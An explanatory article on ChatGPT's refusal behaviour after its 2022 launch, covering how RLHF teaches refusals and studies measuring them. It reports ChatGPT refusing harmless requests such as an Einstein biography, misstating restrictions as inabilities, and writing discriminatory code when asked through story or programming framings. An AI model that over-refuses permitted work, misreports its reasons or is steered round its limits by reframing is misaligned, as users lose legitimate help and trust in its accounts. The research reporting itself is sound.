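# ChatGPT's Refusals at Launch and OpenAI's First Updates, 2022–2023

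## How ChatGPT was trained to refuse

ChatGPT is a chatbot from OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company. It replies to users' questions and requests, taking into account the earlier turns of the conversation. OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).

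A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of what the user asked. ChatGPT refused some requests from its first day. Some of these refusals clearly made sense, but ChatGPT also refused harmless questions and answered some harmful requests. OpenAI changed the model several times in the eleven weeks after launch and then, in February 2023, published an explanation of how it wanted its assistants to behave.

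OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), included two sample refusals. When a user asked for a gory story that glorifies pain, ChatGPT apologised and replied that it was "not programmed to produce violent or gory content". When a user asked how to bully a man called John Doe, ChatGPT replied that bullying is never okay. OpenAI showed each reply next to one from InstructGPT, which wrote the story and offered the bullying tips. OpenAI had built InstructGPT, a set of models it calls ChatGPT's sibling, earlier in 2022 by training its language model GPT-3 to follow written instructions.

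The two siblings behaved so differently largely because of what people taught them after the basic training was over.

### Pre-training

Both models began as language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next word of a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model guesses each next word in an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next word a higher probability. Over billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, along with the biases in the text.

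A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it will not reliably answer a question, let alone decline one. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that such models basically do autocomplete, and that a user who typed in a question might get more questions back. If the prompt were the opening lines of a handbook on poisoning, the model would most likely continue the handbook.

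OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then taught the model how to respond to users, including when to refuse, through fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings.

### Fine-tuning

OpenAI (2022) said in the launch post that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. It gave no dataset sizes for ChatGPT, so the best guide to the scale of the work is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

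OpenAI first had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. It called these people AI trainers, and later reviewers. It mixed their conversations with the older InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and trained the model to produce the assistant's lines. The model was still learning to predict the next word, but from better examples. If a trainer, writing as the user, asks how to hurt someone and then, as the assistant, declines, the model becomes more likely to decline that sort of request. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did the labelling, and the examples of good behaviour covered roughly 13,000 prompts.

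Ouyang and colleagues had told the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They let the model carry out harmful requests because teaching it to refuse raised design questions that they preferred to leave for later. OpenAI did not say whether it filtered this data before mixing it into ChatGPT's training data. If it did not, ChatGPT learned from some examples that rewarded compliance and others that rewarded refusal.

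Next, OpenAI needed a way to grade replies in bulk. It took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine replies at a time, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then used its trainers' rankings to train a reward model, which scores a reply to a given request. The score is meant to be higher for replies that human raters would prefer.

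A score means nothing by itself. What counts is the gap between two of them. If reply A scores rA and reply B scores rB, then the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

where e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Engineers fit the reward model by comparing these probabilities with what raters actually chose: for each pair, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had assigned to the rater's choice. The error is close to zero for a confident prediction that turned out right, and large for a confident one that turned out wrong.

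In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, a rival AI company, checked the formula's predictions against their own raters' choices. The formula fitted very well when they used only ratings of helpfulness, but the reward model was slightly under-confident once they mixed in ratings of harm. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward models picked the reply a labeller preferred about 72% of the time, or about 70% for labellers whose judgements had not been used to fit the models. Two of their labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

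In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote replies to a stock of requests and the reward model scored each one. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization then adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. This stage doesn't require people to read the replies, and InstructGPT was trained this way on about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although in this stage the feedback is the reward model's estimate of what a person would have preferred. OpenAI did several rounds of ranking and reinforcement learning before launch.

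### A toy example

An example with invented numbers helps show how this affects refusals. Suppose trainers have ranked replies to two dangerous requests and one about baking, and the reward model now gives the scores below. Nobody has ranked replies to the request in the bottom row.

| Request | Score of a refusal | Score of a full answer | Predicted share of raters who prefer the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
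| How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | 2.0 | −1.0 | 95% |
| What could I slip into a drink to make someone ill? | 1.8 | −0.7 | 92% |
| How do I bake bread? | −2.0 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Which garden plants could poison my dog? | 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% |

The question about plants comes from a worried owner, and almost any human rater would want the assistant to answer it. But in the rankings, the words "poison" and "dog" appeared together only in a request that deserved a refusal, so the reward model also gives a high score to refusing the plant question.

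If the model starts out refusing the plant question one time in ten, its average reward on that question is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.48. If it refused nine times in ten, the average would be 1.12. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the higher reward, so it learns to refuse more often.

In InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model drifted away from the version that had learned only from written examples. A constant, β, set the strength of the penalty. If there are only two possible replies, training settles where the odds of refusing equal the starting odds (1 to 9) multiplied by e^(0.8/β), where 0.8 is the refusal's lead in score. If β is 1, the odds come to about 1 to 4, and the model refuses a fifth of the time. If β is 0.2, they come to about 6 to 1, and the model refuses six owners in seven. The same modest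 error in the reward model can therefore produce occasional refusals or near-constant ones, depending on a setting unrelated to the question.

A trainer could correct the problem by ranking the list of plants above the refusal. The reward model had assigned that choice a probability of only 31%, so its error on the new comparison would be about 1.17, compared with 0.05 for the request to poison a neighbour's dog. The next fitting would then shift the scores. OpenAI would have to test whether the correction also covered questions about chocolate or cats.

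OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's reward scores at launch, so outsiders cannot trace any particular refusal to the reward model, and the dialogues written by trainers might cause the same over-refusal on their own. But there is decent evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning data can affect a model's behavior broadly. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email when they had not. His team added "something like 30" examples, as he remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it lacked the ability. The model also learned to disclaim many abilities that the examples had not covered. The examples concerned things the model could not do rather than things it should not do, but there is no obvious reason why training on the second kind would generalize less.

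Anthropic reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that its earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The company attributed this to its crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

### No list of forbidden questions

ChatGPT learned to refuse from examples, and the model contains no stored list of banned questions. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that its models' behaviours are "learned from a broad range of data, not programmed explicitly", and likened the process to training a dog. OpenAI gave its trainers written reviewer guidelines, which sketched only a few broad categories because the company could not predict everything that users would type. The model was trained on the conversations the trainers wrote and the rankings they made,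 not on the guidelines themselves. A refusal that the model produces because training made it likely is a learned refusal. The parameters behind it also produce the model's limericks and computer code, and there is no line that an engineer could delete to make the model answer one particular question.

ChatGPT's own wording obscured how it had learned to refuse. In its reply about the gory story, ChatGPT mentioned its programming, then added that it could not supply a story because it could not browse the internet, although writing a story does not require a browser. A stored rule with a stored message would be unlikely to produce this confusion, but a model that had learned several kinds of apology could easily combine two of them. The launch post also has an example of ChatGPT's apologies about missing abilities, in which it explains that it cannot send a user's letter to a neighbour because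 it is a text-based assistant.

Alongside the model, OpenAI ran a separate classifier, its Moderation API, to warn about or block certain types of unsafe content. The classifier only scores text, and other software acts on the score, so OpenAI could adjust or replace this filter without changing ChatGPT's parameters. To change a learned refusal permanently, OpenAI generally had to train the model again. A filter makes a false positive when it flags harmless text, whereas over-refusal occurs when the model itself declines a request that the developer's rules would allow. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content, and acknowledged that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions despite efforts to make it refuse them.

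### What caution costs

In its launch-day list of ChatGPT's limitations, OpenAI also warned that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly. The warning concerned caution about factual errors, and it was one of three reasons OpenAI gave for why plausible-sounding wrong answers are hard to eliminate. The other two were that reinforcement learning has no source of truth, since the reward model scores what raters like, and that a human's written example misleads the model when the human knows something the model does not.

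Eight months earlier, in March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had given a similar warning about harm. They were exploring refusals as a way to have a model sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but noted a risk that models could "over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions". They thought that what a model refuses should probably depend on the application, because some uses carry more risk than others.

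Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They had gathered two sets of comparisons, one in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies and one in which they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it systematically preferred the wrong reply. This is probably because a refusal such as "I can't help with that" is about as harmless as a reply can be but gives the user almost no help.

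But when Bai and colleagues trained on both sets together, the reward model learned to favour help where it was appropriate and a polite refusal where it was not, and larger models handled the mixture better than small ones. They suspected that their own method had made the job harder than necessary, because the crowdworkers trying to provoke the model always steered the conversation towards the worse reply. In *Constitutional AI*, published within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic's researchers aimed for an assistant that is never evasive, one that turns down unethical requests but engages with the user and explains why.

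OpenAI planned to learn from how people used ChatGPT. It promised regular updates, invited users to report problems through the interface, and offered up to $500 in API credits to winners of a feedback contest. OpenAI wrote that it was most interested in harmful outputs that could occur in ordinary use. It also asked for reports of cases where the filter flagged harmless text or missed harmful text, but it did not specifically ask for reports of needless refusals by the model itself.

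## What ChatGPT declined in its first weeks

In *A new AI game*, published four days after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described typing "Give me ideas for crimes to do" into ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied, "I'm sorry, but I cannot do that." It added that crime is against the law and never a good idea, and suggested that a user who felt upset or angry talk to a trusted friend or seek professional help.

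Many early refusals followed this pattern of an apology, a reason and some advice. ChatGPT often added that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, and it sometimes left out one of the other parts. In *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022), the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose recounted asking it "Who is the best Nazi?" and getting a reply that began "It is not appropriate to ask", without an apology.

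On launch day, OpenAI listed ChatGPT's constant reminders that it was a language model among its faults. It blamed "over-optimization" and its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Over-optimization can occur when the reward model slightly overrates a stock sentence and reinforcement learning then pushes ChatGPT to use it too often. This may also be why the refusals sounded so alike, though OpenAI did not say so.

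The advice could be misplaced. Willison was playing a game in which the player tries to talk ChatGPT into listing crimes, and he was not upset or angry.

### Rules and inabilities

A model that responds "I cannot do that" may be able to do what the user asks but have learned a rule against it, or it may lack the ability or the information. Two years after the launch, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, used this distinction between "should not" and "cannot" to classify refusals into 16 categories. They drew on earlier research and on thousands of refusals in public datasets that developers use for fine-tuning.

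The "should not" categories include requests that are illegal, invade someone's privacy, or call for sexual, racist or violent material. The "cannot" categories include requests that need a skill the model lacks or a medium it cannot use, such as images for a text-only model. They also include requests that rest on a false premise or ask for information the model never had, such as news from after its training data ended.

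Some requests belong in both groups. For example, a request for a gruesome picture breaks a text-only model's rules, and the model can't produce images anyway. Von Recum and colleagues therefore let one refusal fall into several categories. They considered a category for appeals to ethics but dropped it because such appeals appeared in so many other kinds of refusal.

One of their "should not" categories covers refusals that follow from a developer's standing instructions, which the model receives along with the user's message. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI invites everyone to test new AI-powered chatbot* (2022), OpenAI placed its own special prompt ahead of everything a user typed. Some of ChatGPT's early refusals may therefore have resulted partly from that prompt and partly from training, and users had no way to tell.

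### Crime, hatred and violence

Requests for help with crime are the clearest "should not" cases. Ars Technica reported the day after launch that ChatGPT would not explain how to build a bomb, because answering would go against its "programming and purpose". According to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* (2022), a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ChatGPT also refused when a user asked directly how to break into a house, but answered when a character in a story asked the same thing.

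ChatGPT also turned down requests for hateful text. When Ido Vock, a journalist at the British magazine New Statesman, typed "write me a racist story", ChatGPT replied that it was not programmed to generate offensive or harmful content and was "not capable" of doing so. But *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem* (Vock, 2022) showed that other prompts produced several paragraphs of racism. The reply presented a restriction as an inability, which would have misled users who believed it about what the model could write.

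ChatGPT's reply to Roose's question about Nazis shows how broadly the model applied this sort of rule. The question sounds provocative, but it has a reasonable answer, since Oskar Schindler was a Nazi party member who saved more than a thousand Jews. In the part of the reply that Roose quoted, ChatGPT said only that the party's ideology and actions were reprehensible.

ChatGPT also resisted requests for violent stories, such as the gory one OpenAI used as a sample. The early reports from Ars Technica and the BBC did not mention sexual requests. ChatGPT did allow some mild flirtation. When Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, asked for a remark on mind and reality in the style of a slightly drunk man flirting in a bar, ChatGPT wrote one that ended with an invitation back to the man's place.

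The same transcripts, which Shanahan (2022) published as *Early Conversations with ChatGPT*, contain an example of caution with no obvious rule behind it. When Shanahan asked for the safest way to crush a banana with a piano, ChatGPT advised him not to do it, since he might damage the piano or injure someone, and recommended a fork or a blender. It also advised against using a cat. In another conversation Shanahan said he was a performance artist, and ChatGPT wished him luck and told him how to clean the piano afterwards.

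The model had probably learned to warn people against anything that might cause damage, since OpenAI is unlikely to have written a guideline about pianos. The banana reply is a mild over-refusal that few people would have bothered to report.

### Opinions and feelings

ChatGPT also declined to take sides. Roose found it hard to get a strong opinion out of it on charged political debates, and usually got an even-handed summary of what each side believed. In February 2023, Wikipedia's article on ChatGPT cited the BBC for the statement that ChatGPT was not allowed to "express political opinions". The refusal was only partial, because ChatGPT would discuss the subject without giving a view of its own.

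ChatGPT also refused to give its opinions or beliefs when asked, according to *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, an article by the German AI news site The Decoder. The site suggested that OpenAI may have learned from the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient because it said so when he asked leading questions.

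But ChatGPT was not always consistent about this. When Shanahan asked it to convince him that it was conscious, it claimed to hear typing on a keyboard and to feel the chair beneath it. After he asked what the keyboard looked like, it instead described itself as a virtual assistant that could only process text. Five of its later replies contained nearly the same sentence, denying that it could experience thoughts or emotions the way a human does.

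ChatGPT said that it could not have feelings, not that it should not discuss them, and many people would agree that a chatbot has no feelings to report. But the model could produce a claim of consciousness as easily as a denial, so its denial is evidence of which replies OpenAI's trainers preferred and very little evidence about whether it has an inner life. ChatGPT also gave a misleading explanation for its denials, telling Shanahan that its responses came from "pre-determined algorithms and rules", although it had learned its behaviour from examples.

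### What ChatGPT claimed it could not do

ChatGPT's refusals to discuss current events reflected a real limitation. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on text from before the last quarter of 2021, and ChatGPT could not look anything up. The Decoder found that it declined questions about current topics, citing its lack of internet access. The BBC's *ChatGPT* (2022), a news report from the first week, called it "a cautious interviewee". Asked what social impact systems like itself would have, ChatGPT said that this was hard to predict. Asked whether it had learned from Twitter data, it said that it did not know.

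The Decoder reported that ChatGPT gave the same excuse about the internet when users asked about people, which is harder to justify. Stewart Baker, a lawyer who hosts a podcast on technology law, reported that it refused to give a biography of one of his guests, or even of Albert Einstein. In *ChatGPT Successfully Imitates a Talented Sociopath with Too Many Lawyers* (2022), Baker wrote that the reason was "almost certainly" data protection law.

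But data protection law mostly covers the living, and Einstein died in 1955. ChatGPT may instead have over-generalised from training examples that taught it to disclaim abilities.

ChatGPT sometimes gave up on problems it had enough information to solve. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that when one user gave it a word problem about relationships in a family of only three people, it concluded that the answer was "not possible to determine".

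ChatGPT also made the opposite mistake, answering when it should have admitted ignorance. When Roose asked for the opening monologue of a late-night show, it wrote topical jokes about Donald Trump pulling out of the Paris climate accord, which was years-old news, without mentioning that its knowledge was out of date. In a tweet reproduced by Ars Technica, the physicist Michael Nielsen described asking about an interesting-sounding book that ChatGPT had mentioned, then being unable to find it on Amazon or Google Books. The truthful reply to requests like these is a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the refusals in a model's training data affect how often it makes things up, as well as how safely it behaves.

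### OpenAI's own samples

OpenAI chose sample conversations for the launch post, and three of them compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT to "demonstrate safety mitigations". Two were the violent story and the request to bully John Doe. In the third, a user asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015.

InstructGPT accepted the premise that Columbus had come to the modern United States and wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to pretend he had come and described what might surprise him about the country today. ChatGPT rejected the request about bullying. OpenAI evidently counted both of ChatGPT's replies as safety improvements.

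Another sample that OpenAI picked to show ChatGPT at its best has it helping to debug a program. It first replied, sensibly, that it could not say what was wrong without more context, which is close to the "missing context" refusals that von Recum and colleagues describe. It then wrongly suggested that a channel (a link through which parts of a program pass data) might never be closed, although the second line of the user's code closes it.

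The comparisons show what OpenAI was aiming for, but they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT usually behaved. OpenAI selected them, showed a single reply from each model, and did not report how often ChatGPT would refuse the same prompt over repeated attempts.

### Requests it should have declined

On 4 December, Steven Piantadosi, who heads a computation and language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, posted on Twitter ChatGPT's replies to his requests for short Python programs. One request was for a program to decide whether a person should be tortured, and ChatGPT wrote code that returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

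A reporter at The Intercept (2022), an American news site, then tried requests that a homeland security agency might make. When asked how to identify air travellers who posed a security risk, ChatGPT outlined a program that raised a traveller's risk score for being Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or for having visited those countries. Among the passengers it invented as examples, John Smith, an American who had been to Syria and Iraq, scored 3, and Ali Mohammad scored 4 because he was a Syrian national. ChatGPT also wrote code for choosing which houses of worship to put under surveillance.

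ChatGPT sometimes refused. On one occasion it told the reporter that "such a program would be discriminatory" and would violate people's rights to privacy and freedom of movement, but it wrote the code after repeated requests.

OpenAI has not explained why ChatGPT refused to write a racist story but then wrote racist code. A plausible explanation is that its trainers had seen many requests for openly hateful text and far fewer for discriminatory software. A request for a Python function looks like ordinary programming work, which the model had learned to do. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, told The Intercept that people may see such output as more objective because a machine produced it. If she is right, the code was arguably more harmful than the story would have been.

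Piantadosi had also asked for a program to judge whether someone would be a good scientist from their race and gender. In *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, the Bloomberg reporter Davey Alba (2022) wrote that the code ChatGPT produced approved only White or Asian men. Alba added that OpenAI had since updated ChatGPT, which now replied that using race or gender for this purpose was not appropriate.

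The update is hard to confirm from one new reply. Vock's article, published on 9 December, still described ChatGPT as suggesting only white men. Vock may have run the test before the change or worded the request differently. Or the model may not have changed at all, since ChatGPT could give different answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI had warned at launch.

Another early tester, Mike Pearl of the technology site Mashable, judged that ChatGPT's "taboo avoidance system is pretty comprehensive", the BBC reported. Vock, however, repeatedly got bigoted text by asking ChatGPT to write as a bigoted character. Both findings would make sense if ChatGPT was good at recognising plainly worded offensive requests but much worse at recognising disguised ones.

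### How much the screenshots prove

Much of this evidence began as screenshots that users posted because they were funny or shocking. Roose counted hundreds that went viral. More than a million people had signed up within five days, so hundreds of striking failures are almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT failed. If each of those people had asked one borderline question, a failure rate of one in a thousand would have produced at least 1,000 bad replies and a rate of one in ten at least 100,000, and Twitter might have looked much the same in both cases.

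A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages, which could affect ChatGPT's replies. Willison noticed that opening with the request for crimes made the model much harder to trick afterwards. A screenshot also does not show how many times the user tried before getting that reply.

The press coverage adds less independent confirmation than the number of articles suggests. Alba's article and the start of The Intercept's both draw on Piantadosi's experiments. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms connected with AI, grouped Alba's article with others under a single incident with 11 reports. The Intercept's reporter and Vock ran their own tests and got similar results, which is good evidence that the failures were real and fairly easy to produce. Shanahan's transcripts include whole conversations, but he was deliberately probing ChatGPT's limits.

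Needless refusals are probably under-represented in accounts of ChatGPT's first weeks, because a chatbot declining to write a short biography is less newsworthy than one writing a program about torture.

### Altman's answer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that people who got biased results press the "thumbs down" button to help improve the technology. The BBC quoted his tweet about AI development in general, in which he wrote, "We will sometimes make really bad decisions".

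Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that OpenAI made users responsible for fixing the problem. He wanted "a serious look at the architecture, training data and goals". Kanta Dihal, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Vock that having people filter bigotry out of hundreds of billions of words would make training vastly more expensive, and that subtler racism would still be hard to remove. Some commentators, by contrast, were already calling OpenAI's safety measures censorship.

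Altman had a point, since no company could have listed in advance everything a million people would type. But users would report only the failures they recognised and objected to. Someone who actually wanted a program to score airline passengers by nationality would have had no reason to press the button.

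## Why a reworded request got a different answer

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI warned that the model was sensitive to "tweaks to the input phrasing" and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. Its refusals could change in the same way.

ChatGPT could respond differently to a reworded request, but also to the same request sent twice. A user who got an answer after rewording a refused request therefore could not tell whether the new wording was the reason. Testing that requires sending each wording many times and comparing how often the model refuses. Most of the examples that circulated in the first months showed only one reply to each wording.

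### Jokes and poems

The clearest examples change only one word of the request. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke about men, and it told one with a punchline about a "variety pack". When they asked for a joke about women, it apologised and declined, saying jokes that are "derogatory towards women" or other groups are not appropriate. The request did not mention derogatory jokes, and the stated reason would apply equally to jokes about men.

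Another pair of requests led to a political dispute. According to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, a 2023 USA Today article, ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes", saying it was not programmed to produce content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature". But it did write admiringly about Joe Biden, calling him "a leader with a heart so true". If ChatGPT had been applying a rule against political content, it should have refused both requests.

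The poems are weaker evidence than the jokes because the article says only that someone asked ChatGPT to describe the sitting president. If one user asked for praise and another for a description, their requests differed in more than the name.

Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told USA Today that ChatGPT's training taught it to avoid politically charged topics and to take care with questions about marginalised or vulnerable groups. Such training could easily produce the difference between the two jokes. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT treated a poem about Trump as political but not one about Biden, unless the model had learned to associate Trump's name with controversy, which could happen whatever its political leaning.

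Reuter and Schulze of Michigan State University tested some of the political complaints. They took 21 prompts from a New York Post article that accused ChatGPT of bias, reconstructing the wording where the original posts had disappeared, and saw most of the same behaviour. They also had ChatGPT list 100 notable American political figures and put the names into eight template sentences, which ranged from asking for a poem praising the person to asking for one about murdering them. Changing only the name could make ChatGPT refuse a request it would otherwise fulfil.

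*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) ran a similar comparison on 18 language models, asking about the neutral, positive and negative aspects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. Refusal rates differed between models, but each model showed a pattern that favoured Biden. The researchers noticed that their refusal-detection software was biased towards classifying replies about Trump as refusals, so they replaced both names with letters before scoring. Other automated counts of refusals could have the same problem.

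Which leader a request names still seems to matter. In July 2026, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* reported on a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

### Counting refusals

Reuter and Schulze also wanted enough data to find out what triggered refusals. They collected 1,706 usable replies: 21 to the New York Post prompts, 700 to the prompts about politicians, and 985 to questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. They labelled each reply by hand.

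They expected two categories, compliance and refusal, but after reading more than 2,000 replies they concluded that ChatGPT's behaviour formed a continuum. They ended up with these labels:

| What ChatGPT did | Replies | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Did what the user asked | 1,060 | Compliance |
| Rejected the request outright | 346 | Refusal |
| Answered a related but more acceptable question | 215 | Refusal |
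| Contradicted an assumption in the question | 61 | Refusal |
| Gave an answer but disowned it | 21 | Refusal |
| Counselled the user about ethics or safety | 3 | Refusal |

In all, 646 of the replies (38%) were refusals, and only a little over half of those were flat rejections. Reuter and Schulze also set aside 15 replies in which ChatGPT asked for more information or wrote something incoherent.

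Some of the labels are debatable. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT's correction of the user who thought Columbus had arrived in 2015 as an improvement, but it would count as a refusal here because it contradicted an assumption. And a user who gets an answer with a disclaimer still has the answer. If contradictions and answers with disclaimers counted as compliance instead, the refusal rate would fall to 33%. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users met a refusal, since Reuter and Schulze had sought out offensive prompts.

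The Quora questions allow a better comparison. Quora had labelled some of them "insincere", meaning the person asking seemed to want to shock, offend or make a point rather than get an answer. Reuter and Schulze sampled 400 sincere and 600 insincere questions. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones.

ChatGPT's answers were only roughly related to the intent behind a question. One user sincerely asked how destructive the biggest possible bomb made from all the world's uranium would be. ChatGPT declined, saying that it was "not programmed to promote violence", and urged the user to promote peace. An estimate of the explosion would not have helped anyone build a weapon, and nobody could collect all the world's uranium. Yet ChatGPT did answer the insincere question "Does America really exist?", confirming that it does.

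Reuter and Schulze sent their prompts in 2023 through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets software query the model without the ChatGPT website. OpenAI had already changed the model several times by then, so their figures are good evidence of how the model behind ChatGPT behaved that spring, but only indirect evidence of how the launch version behaved.

### Could anyone predict a refusal?

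If refusals followed simple rules, a program should be able to predict them from the question alone. Reuter and Schulze tried to build such a program in stages.

The researchers first trained BERT, a Google language model that can learn to sort texts into categories, to identify refusals among ChatGPT's replies. Its labels matched their hand labels 96.5% of the time. The task was fairly easy because refusals were full of expressions such as "sorry", "cannot" and "AI language model". They then used it to label ChatGPT's replies to another 10,000 Quora questions, and trained a second version of BERT to predict the label from the question alone. On the 985 questions they had labelled by hand, its predictions were right 75.9% of the time.

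That score is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Reuter and Schulze gave none, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If ChatGPT complied with 93% of 400 sincere questions and 53% of 600 insincere ones, it complied with about 690 of the 1,000. A program that always guessed "complies" would therefore be right about 69% of the time. The true figure may differ slightly because 15 of the 1,000 sampled questions are missing from the test set. Knowing whether Quora considered a question sincere wouldn't improve the guess, because ChatGPT complied with more than half of the insincere ones too.

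BERT thus gained about seven of a possible 31 points over a constant guess. It had learned part of the pattern in which questions ChatGPT declined, but missed most of it.

The second program's errors have several possible causes. The first program made some mistakes, so the second learned from partly wrong labels. Ten thousand questions may have been too few. Some refusals may also have been impossible to predict because ChatGPT would not have given the same answer twice. Reuter and Schulze expected this randomness to limit the accuracy of any prediction, though they doubted that they had reached that limit. They left testing this, by sending each question several times, to later work.

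### Chance

ChatGPT chooses each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, which are adjusted by a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely words more strongly, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one.

The first few words matter most for a refusal. If a reply begins "I'm sorry, but", the model will almost certainly go on to decline, because that is how such sentences normally continue. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would open with an apology 60% of the time and start answering 40% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of an apology. The odds at another temperature are 1.5 raised to the power of one divided by that temperature. At 0.3, the odds are about 3.9 to 1, so the model apologises 79% of the time. At zero it always apologises. The user sees only a refusal on one attempt and perhaps an answer on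 the next.

A model that usually refuses a request can still seem inconsistent. If it refuses 90% of the time, five attempts have about a 41% chance of producing at least one refusal and one answer. If ChatGPT had been equally likely to decline or provide a joke about either sex, a user who asked for one joke about men and one about women would have got one joke and one refusal half the time. A single pair of replies is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment.

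Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary by chance. He sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, across four temperatures, to four fairly small, publicly downloadable models. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. Over five attempts, 13% to 24% of requests got mixed labels at a temperature of 1, compared with 5% to 12% at zero.

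There should have been no variation at a temperature of zero. Larsen attributes what remained partly to small rounding differences in the computer chips and partly to the judge, which sometimes labeled the same kind of reply differently. Results also varied with the choice of judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, 27% of requests got mixed labels under one judge and 32% under another.

These models were later and smaller than ChatGPT, and Larsen tested them on harmful requests rather than on harmless ones they might needlessly refuse. But the mechanism is the same, so chance very likely accounts for some of the inconsistency that users saw in 2022.

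### Words that set off refusals

Chance affects every request, whatever its wording. It can't explain why some words consistently attract refusals.

Reuter and Schulze looked for such words by fitting a simpler statistical model, which gives each word or short phrase its own weight, to the 10,000 Quora questions. The strongest predictors of refusal included "trump", insults such as "stupid", and plural names of groups such as "girls", "men", "indians" and "muslims". Phrases such as "what are", which tend to open requests for definitions or lists, predicted compliance.

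ChatGPT may have reacted to the group names themselves, or people who name whole groups may ask worse questions. Reuter and Schulze acknowledged this ambiguity in the case of controversial figures. The word "men" predicted refusal across thousands of questions, yet ChatGPT told the joke about men, so a word can raise the chance of a refusal without guaranteeing one.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested whether single words affected refusals in eight downloadable models. They took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. They collected ten replies to each version, which made them much less likely to mistake chance for an effect of wording. The synonyms cut the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that they expected to be unimportant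 changed the rate by two points at most.

Researchers also made a model refuse harmless requests by adding a single alarming word unrelated to the request. They tested this on 20 prompts that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than when they added neutral words. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the alarming word as part of what the user wanted.

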